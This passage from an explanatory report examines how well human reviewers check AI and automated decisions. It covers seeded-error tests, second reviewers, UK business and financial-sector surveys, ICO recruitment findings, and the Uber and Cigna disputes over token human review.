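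This is a randomised trial on professionals, so it is better evidence for changing the review procedure than the experiment with meals. But the doctors got both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The lights may also work less well outside a trial, because other models can probably spot an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three models make the same error about pension insurance, the light will be green and the reviewer will have a new reason to stop checking.

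An easier change is to tell reviewers to be critical. In the field experiment with loan officers described earlier, this instruction made their decisions more accurate and fairer. It is the only one of these remedies that has been tested on financial staff.

Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons for agreeing, as well as for disagreeing, is only a recommendation so far. If the rule were loosely worded, a reviewer could satisfy it by copying the AI's rationale. An entry would be harder to fake if it had to name one fact the reviewer had checked outside the AI's draft, such as "old fund's annual statement, page 3: no insurance".

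Seeded errors can serve as practice as well as an audit. At airports, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the baggage screener afterwards whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers carry them, and they get the immediate feedback that Bansal's participants needed in order to learn.

Advice reviewers have the same problem with rare errors as screeners, but the two tasks are only loosely similar. A screener looks for an object in the picture, whereas the fault in the pension file was a question that nobody had asked. Practice on planted arithmetic errors might even teach reviewers to spend their time on arithmetic instead of looking for missing questions. A separate trial is therefore needed to test whether practice on planted errors improves the review of advice.

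### Workload and a second reviewer

None of these trials varied the number of files a person had to review, so they don't show whether limiting caseload helps. The doctors in Qazi's trial followed bad advice even with 12.5 minutes per case, so extra time alone may not be enough. A firm could test caseload limits by giving the same seeded files to comparable reviewers, some working at 60 files a day and others at 120, and comparing how many errors each group catches and how many wrong changes it makes.

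The case for a second human reviewer is also based more on argument than on trials. How much a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table covers 1,000 files, 40 of them wrong. It assumes that the reviewers judge independently and that each catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of sound advice. It again assumes that a missed error costs a client $5,000 and a wrong change $500.

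| Arrangement | Errors missed | Sound advice wrongly changed | Wrong advice after review | Cost to clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 19 | 35 | $90,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can change the advice | 6 | 38 | 44 | $51,000 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to a change | 26 | 0 | 26 | $128,000 |

Letting either reviewer change the advice leaves more files with wrong advice than having no review, but it costs clients the least because it misses few of the expensive errors. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, it is better to require both reviewers to agree on a change. This also adds little work, since the second reviewer only has to look at the 43 files that the first wanted to change.

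Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. A second reviewer who can see that the first approved a file may approve it too, so the firm should hide the first decision. Two reviewers who took the same course may also both forget to ask about insurance. A pensions specialist and someone who knows insurance would probably catch more errors together than two pensions specialists.

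## Records of real reviews and surveys of firms

Most British firms that use AI report that a person checks its output, but this answer usually comes from a manager describing other people's work over the telephone. Records of what reviewers did with actual files are much rarer. The most useful recent ones come from recruitment and suggest that employers overestimate how much their staff check.

### What businesses say about checking

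When the ICO assessed the likely effects of its new guidance, it cited a finding that 84% of businesses that use AI check what it produces. The figure comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned in early 2025. The survey covered 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees. The table shows how the 700 that used AI described human involvement.

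| Human input or checking of AI outputs | Share of businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| Significant | 67% |
| Some | 17% |
| A little | 10% |
| None | 2% |
| It varies, or don't know | 4% |

The 84% is the sum of the top two rows. One manager might use "significant" for a line-by-line comparison with the client's file and another for a quick read before sending. The answers also mention "input", so a business might count an employee who wrote the instructions and tidied up the draft without comparing it with anything.

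The interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, who may know the firm's policy better than what staff actually do. DSIT also warns that the survey can't detect "shadow AI", which staff use without the firm's knowledge. The survey's answers about checks therefore leave out those tools.

DSIT's researchers also held 100 longer interviews. Most businesses said that someone always reviewed the outputs, but the reviewer was usually the person who had used the AI. Only a few had a set procedure, typically a checklist. One very small business used ChatGPT to write blog posts and relied on the employee who had asked for the post to know the subject well enough to proofread it.

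Having the person who prompted a language model also review its draft is a reasonable way to check a blog post, but a weak way to check advice. If an adviser asks the model whether a client should switch pension funds and forgets to mention insurance, they will probably forget it again when reading the draft. A colleague who is new to the file is more likely to notice the omission.

Some businesses didn't check at all, often because they rarely used AI or had only just started. A large firm that used ChatGPT for time-saving tasks told the researchers, "There is no oversight required," which may well be true of those tasks. The 84% figure mostly covers work in which a mistake does little harm. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, 72% named marketing as an area for it and 72% named administration, compared with 29% for finance and 16% for legal work. The survey also didn't target health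 care, so it provides almost no information about clinicians.

Checking was somewhat more common in business services and administration (91%), the category that includes law and accountancy firms. It was least common in mid-sized businesses (77%), compared with 87% in both the largest and smallest.

The government repeated the survey in 2026, with 3,503 interviews from January to April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). Saxton (2026) reports in *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* that the share of businesses using AI doubled from 16% to 32%, while the share of AI-using businesses reporting at least some checking fell from 84% to 81%. Among businesses with 50 to 249 employees, 8% reported no checking, compared with under 1% of large ones. Saxton guesses that in medium-sized firms several teams start using AI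 before anyone has the authority to oversee it.

Saxton, who publishes a framework of AI controls, emphasizes the three-point fall, but it could easily be chance, since the first survey had 700 AI users and the second probably had more than 1,000. The doubling matters more, because businesses that used AI without reporting at least some checking rose from about 26 in every 1,000 in 2025 to about 61 in 2026. There are more than twice as many such businesses even if the typical user is as careful as before.

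The businesses interviewed in 2026 mostly had no written policy on AI, but they thought responsibility lay with the human user, "not the AI itself". An employee in such a firm is responsible for the AI's output but has no instructions on how to check it.

Commercial polls report even more favourable answers. In a survey of 1,000 British business decision-makers conducted for the company UnlikelyAI, 99% said they check AI outputs and 87% said they trust them, according to TechRound. Employees of large organisations reportedly spent an average of 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes "verifying, checking or redoing" its output. If those figures are roughly right, many people do spend time checking. But the second figure includes time spent redoing bad work, and none of these surveys measured how many errors the checks caught.

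### What financial firms say they understand

Financial firms have also rated their own understanding of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA, had responses from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers. Of the firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 34% reported "complete understanding" of the technologies and 46% "partial understanding". The firms mainly attributed the gaps in their understanding to models they had bought. A third of their AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022.

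A firm that knows the pension tool's rule and its gap, but not its code, might answer "partial" and still meet the Australian standard. A firm whose engineers built their own model might answer "complete" without knowing which clients the model serves badly. The first firm is better placed to review advice. The survey measured how confident firms were about a technology, which is only loosely related to whether their reviewers can predict its mistakes.

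Of the firms using AI, 81% applied some method of explaining their models, and over half used three or more. Feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by how much they affect its predictions, was the most common method, at 72%. Shapley values, which estimate each input's contribution by considering the inputs in every possible combination, were second, at 64%.

Neither method would reveal the gap in the pension tool, because both cover only the model's inputs, and insurance isn't one of them.

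Firms also spread responsibility widely. Of the firms using AI, 84% had someone accountable for their overall approach to it. For particular uses, 72% of firms held executives accountable, 64% held developers and data scientists accountable, and 57% held the business staff who used the systems accountable. Most firms named at least three accountable people or bodies, and each could leave the checking to another.

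The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), included more direct questions about suppliers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays the Financial Times's account of the results in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they deeply understood these systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety.

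The 2024 question covered all of a firm's AI and this one covered only bought systems, so the 24% doesn't show that understanding has fallen since then. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. But firms have little reason to understate their knowledge to a regulator, so the low figure is more believable than a high one would have been. At most of these firms, what a reviewer knows about a bought system probably starts with the supplier's account of it.

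The same survey found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given them a high degree of autonomy. Whether humans really control the other firms' agents depends on what those humans do, and firms' own descriptions are unreliable evidence of that.

### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO compared employers' descriptions of their hiring with evidence of how the hiring worked. It engaged with more than 30 employers in the year before it reported in March 2026, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

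Their software typically gives each applicant a "fit" score, based on a written application or a skills test. The recruiter chooses in advance how much weight to give qualities such as resourcefulness. A hiring manager then looks at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and selects by hand who goes through to the next stage.

Most of the employers thought they were using the tools for decision support, because a manager made the selection. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. Some managers approved the low scores as they stood, and in some cases nobody intervened.

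In the ICO's example described earlier, the manager who only glanced at the reds had the applicants' answers and the right training. Formally, the employer had done nearly everything a regulator might ask. But a manager with one job to fill and several good greens has no practical reason to open the reds, and a hiring deadline is a strong reason not to.

Employers couldn't consistently show how they had reduced the risk of managers relying on the scores when applications piled up. Better training would probably not have solved the problem. An employer could instead limit how many applications each manager handles, or hide the scores until the manager has read the answers.

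The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about applicants, and the organisations committed to act on its recommendations. The ICO gives no percentage of employers whose human involvement fell short, and a group of about 30 can't support a national estimate. But the findings are more informative than the surveys, because the ICO did not rely only on what employers believed about themselves.

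They also cast doubt on official figures for automated decisions. In a government survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, though 10% of large ones did. These figures are too low if many employers mislabel their processes in this way. In a survey of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Many recruiters are apparently willing to say that no one reads some applications, but the two surveys asked different people about different things, so neither can be used to correct the other.

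### Which files reviewers read

A reviewer who reads only some files can look much better than they are. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the tool gives 100 of them high scores. Ten of the high scorers are unsuitable, and 20 of the low scorers would have done the job well. The manager reads the high scorers' answers carefully and rejects the low scorers at a glance.

| | High scorers | Low scorers | All applicants |
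|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Tool's mistakes | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Mistakes the manager corrects | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Share of mistakes corrected | 80% | 0% | 27% |

An employer who watched this manager review the high scorers would be impressed. The override rate across all applicants is 1.6%, which a very accurate tool could also produce. The employer would see the problem only by calculating the rate separately for each kind of recommendation and finding that it is zero for 400 people.

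Ordinary experience won't reveal the mistake either. An unsuitable hire soon causes trouble, but an employer never learns that an applicant it rejected was suitable, because that person works somewhere else. Lenders likewise can't see whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

In regulated advice, reviewers may neglect the files with good ratings. If a firm marks recommendations red when the software's confidence is low and green when it is high, reviewers will concentrate on the reds. A client who loses insurance in a pension switch will then be among the greens, because the tool does not detect that anything is missing. A firm may also overlook clients whom the tool advises to do nothing. If a client stays in an expensive fund on the tool's advice, there is no transaction to approve, so the file may never enter a review queue.

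People who choose which outputs to check don't always choose the riskiest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes grading workshops with twelve participants. Some concentrated on borderline cases, where a small error can change a student's result, and others on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Borderline cases are a sensible priority, but a second look at the enjoyable tests probably does the least good.

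This evidence comes from only twelve people and involves students' tests rather than clients' pensions, but an advice firm doesn't need much evidence to justify guarding against this. It can pick files at random from every category, including green files and those of clients told to do nothing, and assign them to reviewers who can't swap them for easier ones.

### Staff who noticed faulty scores

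Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best-known evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes in real work. A technical fault caused the county's screening tool to give some reports about children the wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode those scores more often than correct ones. Green cites this evaluation as an exception to the generally poor record of human oversight.

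The fault worked like an accidental test with seeded errors. The cases were real, so the staff had good reason to take them seriously. The researchers could also tell which scores were wrong without relying on anyone's opinion of the family. Laboratory experiments usually have only one of these advantages.

The most likely explanation is that the staff had evidence besides the score. If a caller describes repeated injuries to a child and the screen shows a very low risk, an employee can see the mismatch without knowing anything about the software. The ICO's hiring managers also had applicants' answers, but many didn't read them. The child-welfare staff presumably had to take in the caller's report as part of their ordinary work, whether or not they trusted the tool.

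A firm could try to reproduce this in a pension review by requiring the reviewer to read the old fund's statement, or speak to the client, before opening the recommendation. The reviewer would then have facts to compare the recommendation with. Similar procedures ask people to decide before they see the AI's advice, but only gathering the facts should take less time than working out a full answer.

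A score counted as "wrong" here only if it differed from the one the tool should have produced. But a correctly calculated score can still give the wrong picture of a family, just as the pension tool applied its threshold correctly and still cost the client $600 a year. Staff who notice a glaring malfunction may miss a flaw in the tool's design, because it affects similar families in the same way every time and so never looks out of place.

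### What an advice firm could learn from its own files

Neither hiring nor child welfare is a close match for regulated advice. A hiring manager needs only one good applicant and can overlook several others, whereas a financial adviser has to get every client's advice right and may face a compensation claim for getting it wrong. These differences might make advice reviewers more careful than the managers the ICO studied. But advice reviewers also face long queues and prominent machine-made ratings, and their mistakes may take longer to surface. A pension client may take years to discover a mistake, whereas a child-welfare caller whose concern was wrongly dismissed would report it again the next week.

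A firm can settle the matter for its own reviewers by having an expert recheck files they have signed. The Los Angeles audit described earlier found major defects in default judgments that the court had granted without the researchers' AI assistant, so a firm should also recheck some files from before it bought its software. If 4% of the files its staff signed before then had serious errors, the same rate afterwards is no reason to blame the AI, but the review still needs improving.

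ASIC's 2019 examination of the Lime FS tools also used client files, but it mainly checked the advice. To judge the reviewers, an auditor needs to know both what the tool recommended and what the client finally received.

Suppose a tool gets 4% of its advice wrong and an expert re-examines 200 signed files. If the reviewers approved everything, about 8 files will contain wrong advice. If they caught 60% of the errors but wrongly changed 2% of the sound advice, about 7 will. These totals are too close to distinguish the two groups of reviewers, so the firm also needs to know where the errors came from. In the first case all 8 came from the tool, whereas in the second about 3 came from the tool and about 4 from the reviewers. The firm would ask the first group whether they were opening the files and train the second to leave sound advice alone. It can trace the errors this way only if it keeps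 the tool's original recommendation alongside the signed version.

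## Court rulings and official investigations of token review

A firm may also need records of its reviews if someone takes it to court. In 2023 Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had investigated drivers before dismissing them for fraud. It lost most of that argument because it couldn't show what the staff had contributed.

Lawsuits can produce unusually detailed accounts of single reviews, since each side looks for evidence that the other would rather leave out. But a lawsuit requires someone who feels wronged and can start a case, so lawsuits can show how reviews fail but not how often. Many also contain allegations that no court has tested. Much of the best-known American case, against the health insurer Cigna, consists of such allegations.

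### Uber's fraud reviewers

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, Uber said software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. An internal protocol required them to examine facts beyond the software's information. WageIndicator's *March 2021* adds that both had to agree to close an account.

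As written, this is a good procedure because it requires two reviewers, each with a veto, to look for evidence that the software didn't produce. In March 2021 a district court was satisfied with it. Uber said in Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands* that the court had confirmed "meaningful human involvement".

The appeal court disagreed in April 2023 for three of the four drivers. It saw no evidence that Uber had contacted those three or let them give their side. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court as saying that the staff's "qualifications and level of knowledge" were unclear. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which staff had talked to a driver after a temporary block before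 deciding whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The remaining driver had a personal interview before Uber closed the account. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible, so it rejected the driver's claim.

The court found that Uber had not shown that its risk team properly reviewed the other three cases, but it did not find that the team had failed to do so. Uber still says that it had "robust processes", including meaningful human review. The team may have investigated each driver carefully, but a judge can't tell whether a review was careful without a record of it.

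The interview is decent evidence, because the driver may have information the software lacks. If the software flags a driver for long detours, for example, the driver can explain that a bridge was closed, and the reviewer can check that against the city's traffic notices. But an interview doesn't prove that the employee would have listened, since an employee could read out the accusation, take down the answer and close the account as planned. The court asked whether a person had really taken part, which is easier to show than that the person could have caught a mistake.

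### The 2026 fine and the SCHUFA ruling

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began in 2020, when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case. Its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers its systems had flagged for suspected fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings.

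Uber disputes the findings and plans to appeal. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The company also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes the fraud suspensions and covers only one year of a case about events from 2018 to 2022.

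The argument about suspensions is largely about timing. Uber says a person always reviewed a fraud case before the company permanently closed the account. But the driver had already stopped earning by then, and lifting the suspension two days later doesn't restore the lost fares. The authority treated the suspension as a separate decision with its own effect on the driver. An insurer that automatically freezes a claim when a model suspects fraud could face the same objection, even if an investigator reviews every frozen claim the following week.

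A firm can also have a person at the right step who contributes too little to the decision. The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in *SCHUFA* (2023), ruling that a credit score itself counts as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The rules on automated decisions can therefore still apply to the score even if a bank employee signs each refusal.

The same reasoning could apply to advice software that a firm buys from a vendor. Suppose the software scores pension switches from 0 to 100, and an adviser approves everything above 70 without looking further. The score then determines the advice, even though the adviser signs it. A firm accused of this would need to show what else the adviser had considered, which Uber failed to do.

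### Cigna's doctors

Uber lost partly because nobody could tell whether its reviewers were qualified. Cigna's reviewers are doctors, so the complaint against it is a different one. Its process, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compares the test or treatment on a claim with Cigna's coverage policy, which specifies the diagnosis codes or other criteria that make the procedure medically necessary. If a claim doesn't meet them, PxDx sends it to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign off the denial.

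PxDx is about as simple as the pension tool with its $500 rule. Cigna (2025) even denies that it is an "algorithm" in its formal answer to the lawsuit. The two sides mainly disagree about what the doctors did.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023 after it refused their claims. In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), they allege that Cigna let doctors sign off denials in batches without really being involved. Citing an article by the news organisation ProPublica, they say the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the allegation about review time inaccurate. It says the doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" submitted with the claim.

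An average of 1.2 seconds per claim would mean 3,000 claims an hour. A doctor could reach that average by spending two minutes on a batch of 100 claims for the same blood test. If all 100 claims had the same test and diagnosis codes, that might be enough time to confirm that the policy doesn't cover the test for that diagnosis, and one check would apply to every claim. Nobody could read 100 patients' notes in that time. So even if the figure is right, the doctors may have properly checked the rule without considering any individual patient.

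Apart from the "other basic information", Cigna's own description of the review lists the same things that PxDx compares. A doctor who looks at the same codes and the same policy will reach the same answer, however long they take. Suppose a physician orders a vitamin test because of symptoms recorded in the patient's notes, but the clinic's billing clerk enters the code for a routine check-up. The codes would support a denial, and the doctor would find the mistake only by reading the notes. Cigna says that its doctors can and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the care was necessary. The substantive review therefore happens after the denial, and only for patients who appeal.

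Cigna asked the US District Court for the Eastern District of California to dismiss the case. In March 2025, the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed some of the claims and let others continue. At this stage, an American judge generally assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether the conduct they describe would break the law, so the order does not establish that Cigna's doctors rubber-stamped anything.

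The patients' health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd thought this conflicted with the plain language of the plan. According to Courthouse News, he described Cigna's reading as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

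The judge dismissed the patients' main claim, for benefits under their plans. By Cigna's account, the patients couldn't point to anything in the plans that required Cigna to pay for the tests or prohibited a system like PxDx. The court also dismissed half of the original named patients because they lacked standing to sue. The surviving claims are that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law.

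A patient may therefore have no right to the money and still have a case about how the insurer refused it. Cigna emphasises that ProPublica reported that PxDx found claims the company had a right to deny. Even if Cigna had a right to deny every claim, the plans promised that a doctor would decide, and the patients say that no doctor did. A sound justification may make advice safe to sign, but it doesn't fulfil a contractual promise that a person will judge the claim.

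According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which both sides filed in August, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two patients now pursuing the case proposed to ask by 29 October for permission to represent a wider class, and Cigna would reply in January 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut, *Snyder*, concerns the same process, and the lawyers agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both cases. If the documents include logs of which records the doctors opened, they will be much better evidence than an average review time.

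### Invented citations

In *Ayinde* (2025), the English High Court dealt with lawyers who had filed invented citations. An invented citation is enough to show, without a time log, that the lawyer didn't look it up, because anyone who looked would have failed to find the case. The lawyers could have checked without knowing anything about language models, except perhaps that they make cases up.

A firm would be in a similar position if its statement of advice listed an annual fee of 0.5% and the fund's own document listed 0.9%. The firm could hardly argue that a reviewer had compared the two. The pension client's lost insurance is different because an omission leaves no such evidence. A reviewer might have read the whole file and not thought about the insurance.

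### What counted as evidence of a real review

The Uber and Cigna disputes include most kinds of evidence a firm could offer to show that its reviewers did more than token review. The table shows how each kind appeared and what it would still leave in doubt.

| Evidence | In the two disputes | Still in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Patients allege an average of 1.2 seconds; Cigna disputes this | What the doctor looked at |
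| Qualifications | Uber didn't make its staff's knowledge clear; Cigna's reviewers are doctors | Whether qualified people used what they knew |
| Access to other facts | Uber's protocol required staff to consider them; Cigna's doctors had "basic information" from the claim | Whether those facts could reveal the software's mistakes |
| Contact with the person | One Uber driver had an interview, and the court accepted that review | Whether a good answer could have changed the result |
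| Power to depart | Either of Uber's two reviewers could block a dismissal | How often anyone did |
| Reasons given | Uber gave details to the driver it interviewed, but not to the other three; Cigna says its letters name the policy applied | Whether the reasons came from the reviewer or the software |

Uber already had several of these on paper. It lacked evidence of what happened in particular cases, which a record of disagreements might have supplied. If Uber had produced twenty cases in which the software suspected fraud and the staff cleared the driver, each with a note of the fact that persuaded them, it would have been hard to call the review symbolic.

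Twenty good decisions still wouldn't show how many mistakes the staff missed. Neither ruling depended on a catch rate, so a firm could satisfy a court like this one and protect its clients badly. A firm whose reviewers catch 90% of seeded errors has strong evidence that they are competent, but a client who sues will ask what the reviewer did with their file. The firm therefore needs test results to know whether its review works, and a short note on each file to defend that review if a client sues.

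These disputes come from ride-hailing and health insurance, so they fit financial advice imperfectly. Advisers normally talk to their clients anyway, so the interview that helped Uber would be weaker evidence of human review in an advice firm. An adviser could discuss a client's goals at length and then accept the software's portfolio without reading it. ASIC's inquiry into the Lime FS tools is closer in subject, but it ended with an agreement to close them, so it offers little guidance on what an individual must do before signing.

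### Explaining a decision to the person affected

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola, a competitor of Uber, to explain the logic behind an automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

The appeal court was more specific in 2023. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight at an aggregate level, completely enough for the driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the court held that this couldn't justify withholding everything.

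The EU Court of Justice set a similar standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that people are owed an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied, not the algorithm itself. A client, like a reviewer under ASIC's guide, therefore does not need the code.

But the reviewer may need a fuller explanation than the client does. The firm could truthfully tell the pension client that the tool compared the two funds' fees and found a saving above its threshold. The reviewer must judge whether the result is right, so they also have to know that the tool ignores insurance.

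The explanation given to the client can still help catch the error. A client who reads that the tool compared only fees may remember the insurance and ask about it. Metikoš gives a related reason for the right, which is that people can't contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. The explanation works best for clients who know something about pensions, so a firm can't rely on it to replace the reviewer.

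Uber responded to the appeal court's order with more information about its human review, but this didn't explain its decisions. Learning that two people in Kraków looked at the file doesn't tell a driver why the software suspected fraud. In October 2023, the district court ruled that Uber had failed to comply for two drivers, because it had disclosed nothing meaningful about the factors or logic in the automated part. The judge thought that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. The drivers' union ADCU reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the penalty was €4,000 a day and had reached €584,000 by the time of the ruling.

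The appeal court held that the right applies only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. The objection seems right, because under the Dutch reading the driver who got an interview had a weaker claim to learn how the software worked than the three who got none. An employee who conducts such an interview should therefore find out beforehand why the software flagged the driver, or the driver won't know which trips to explain.
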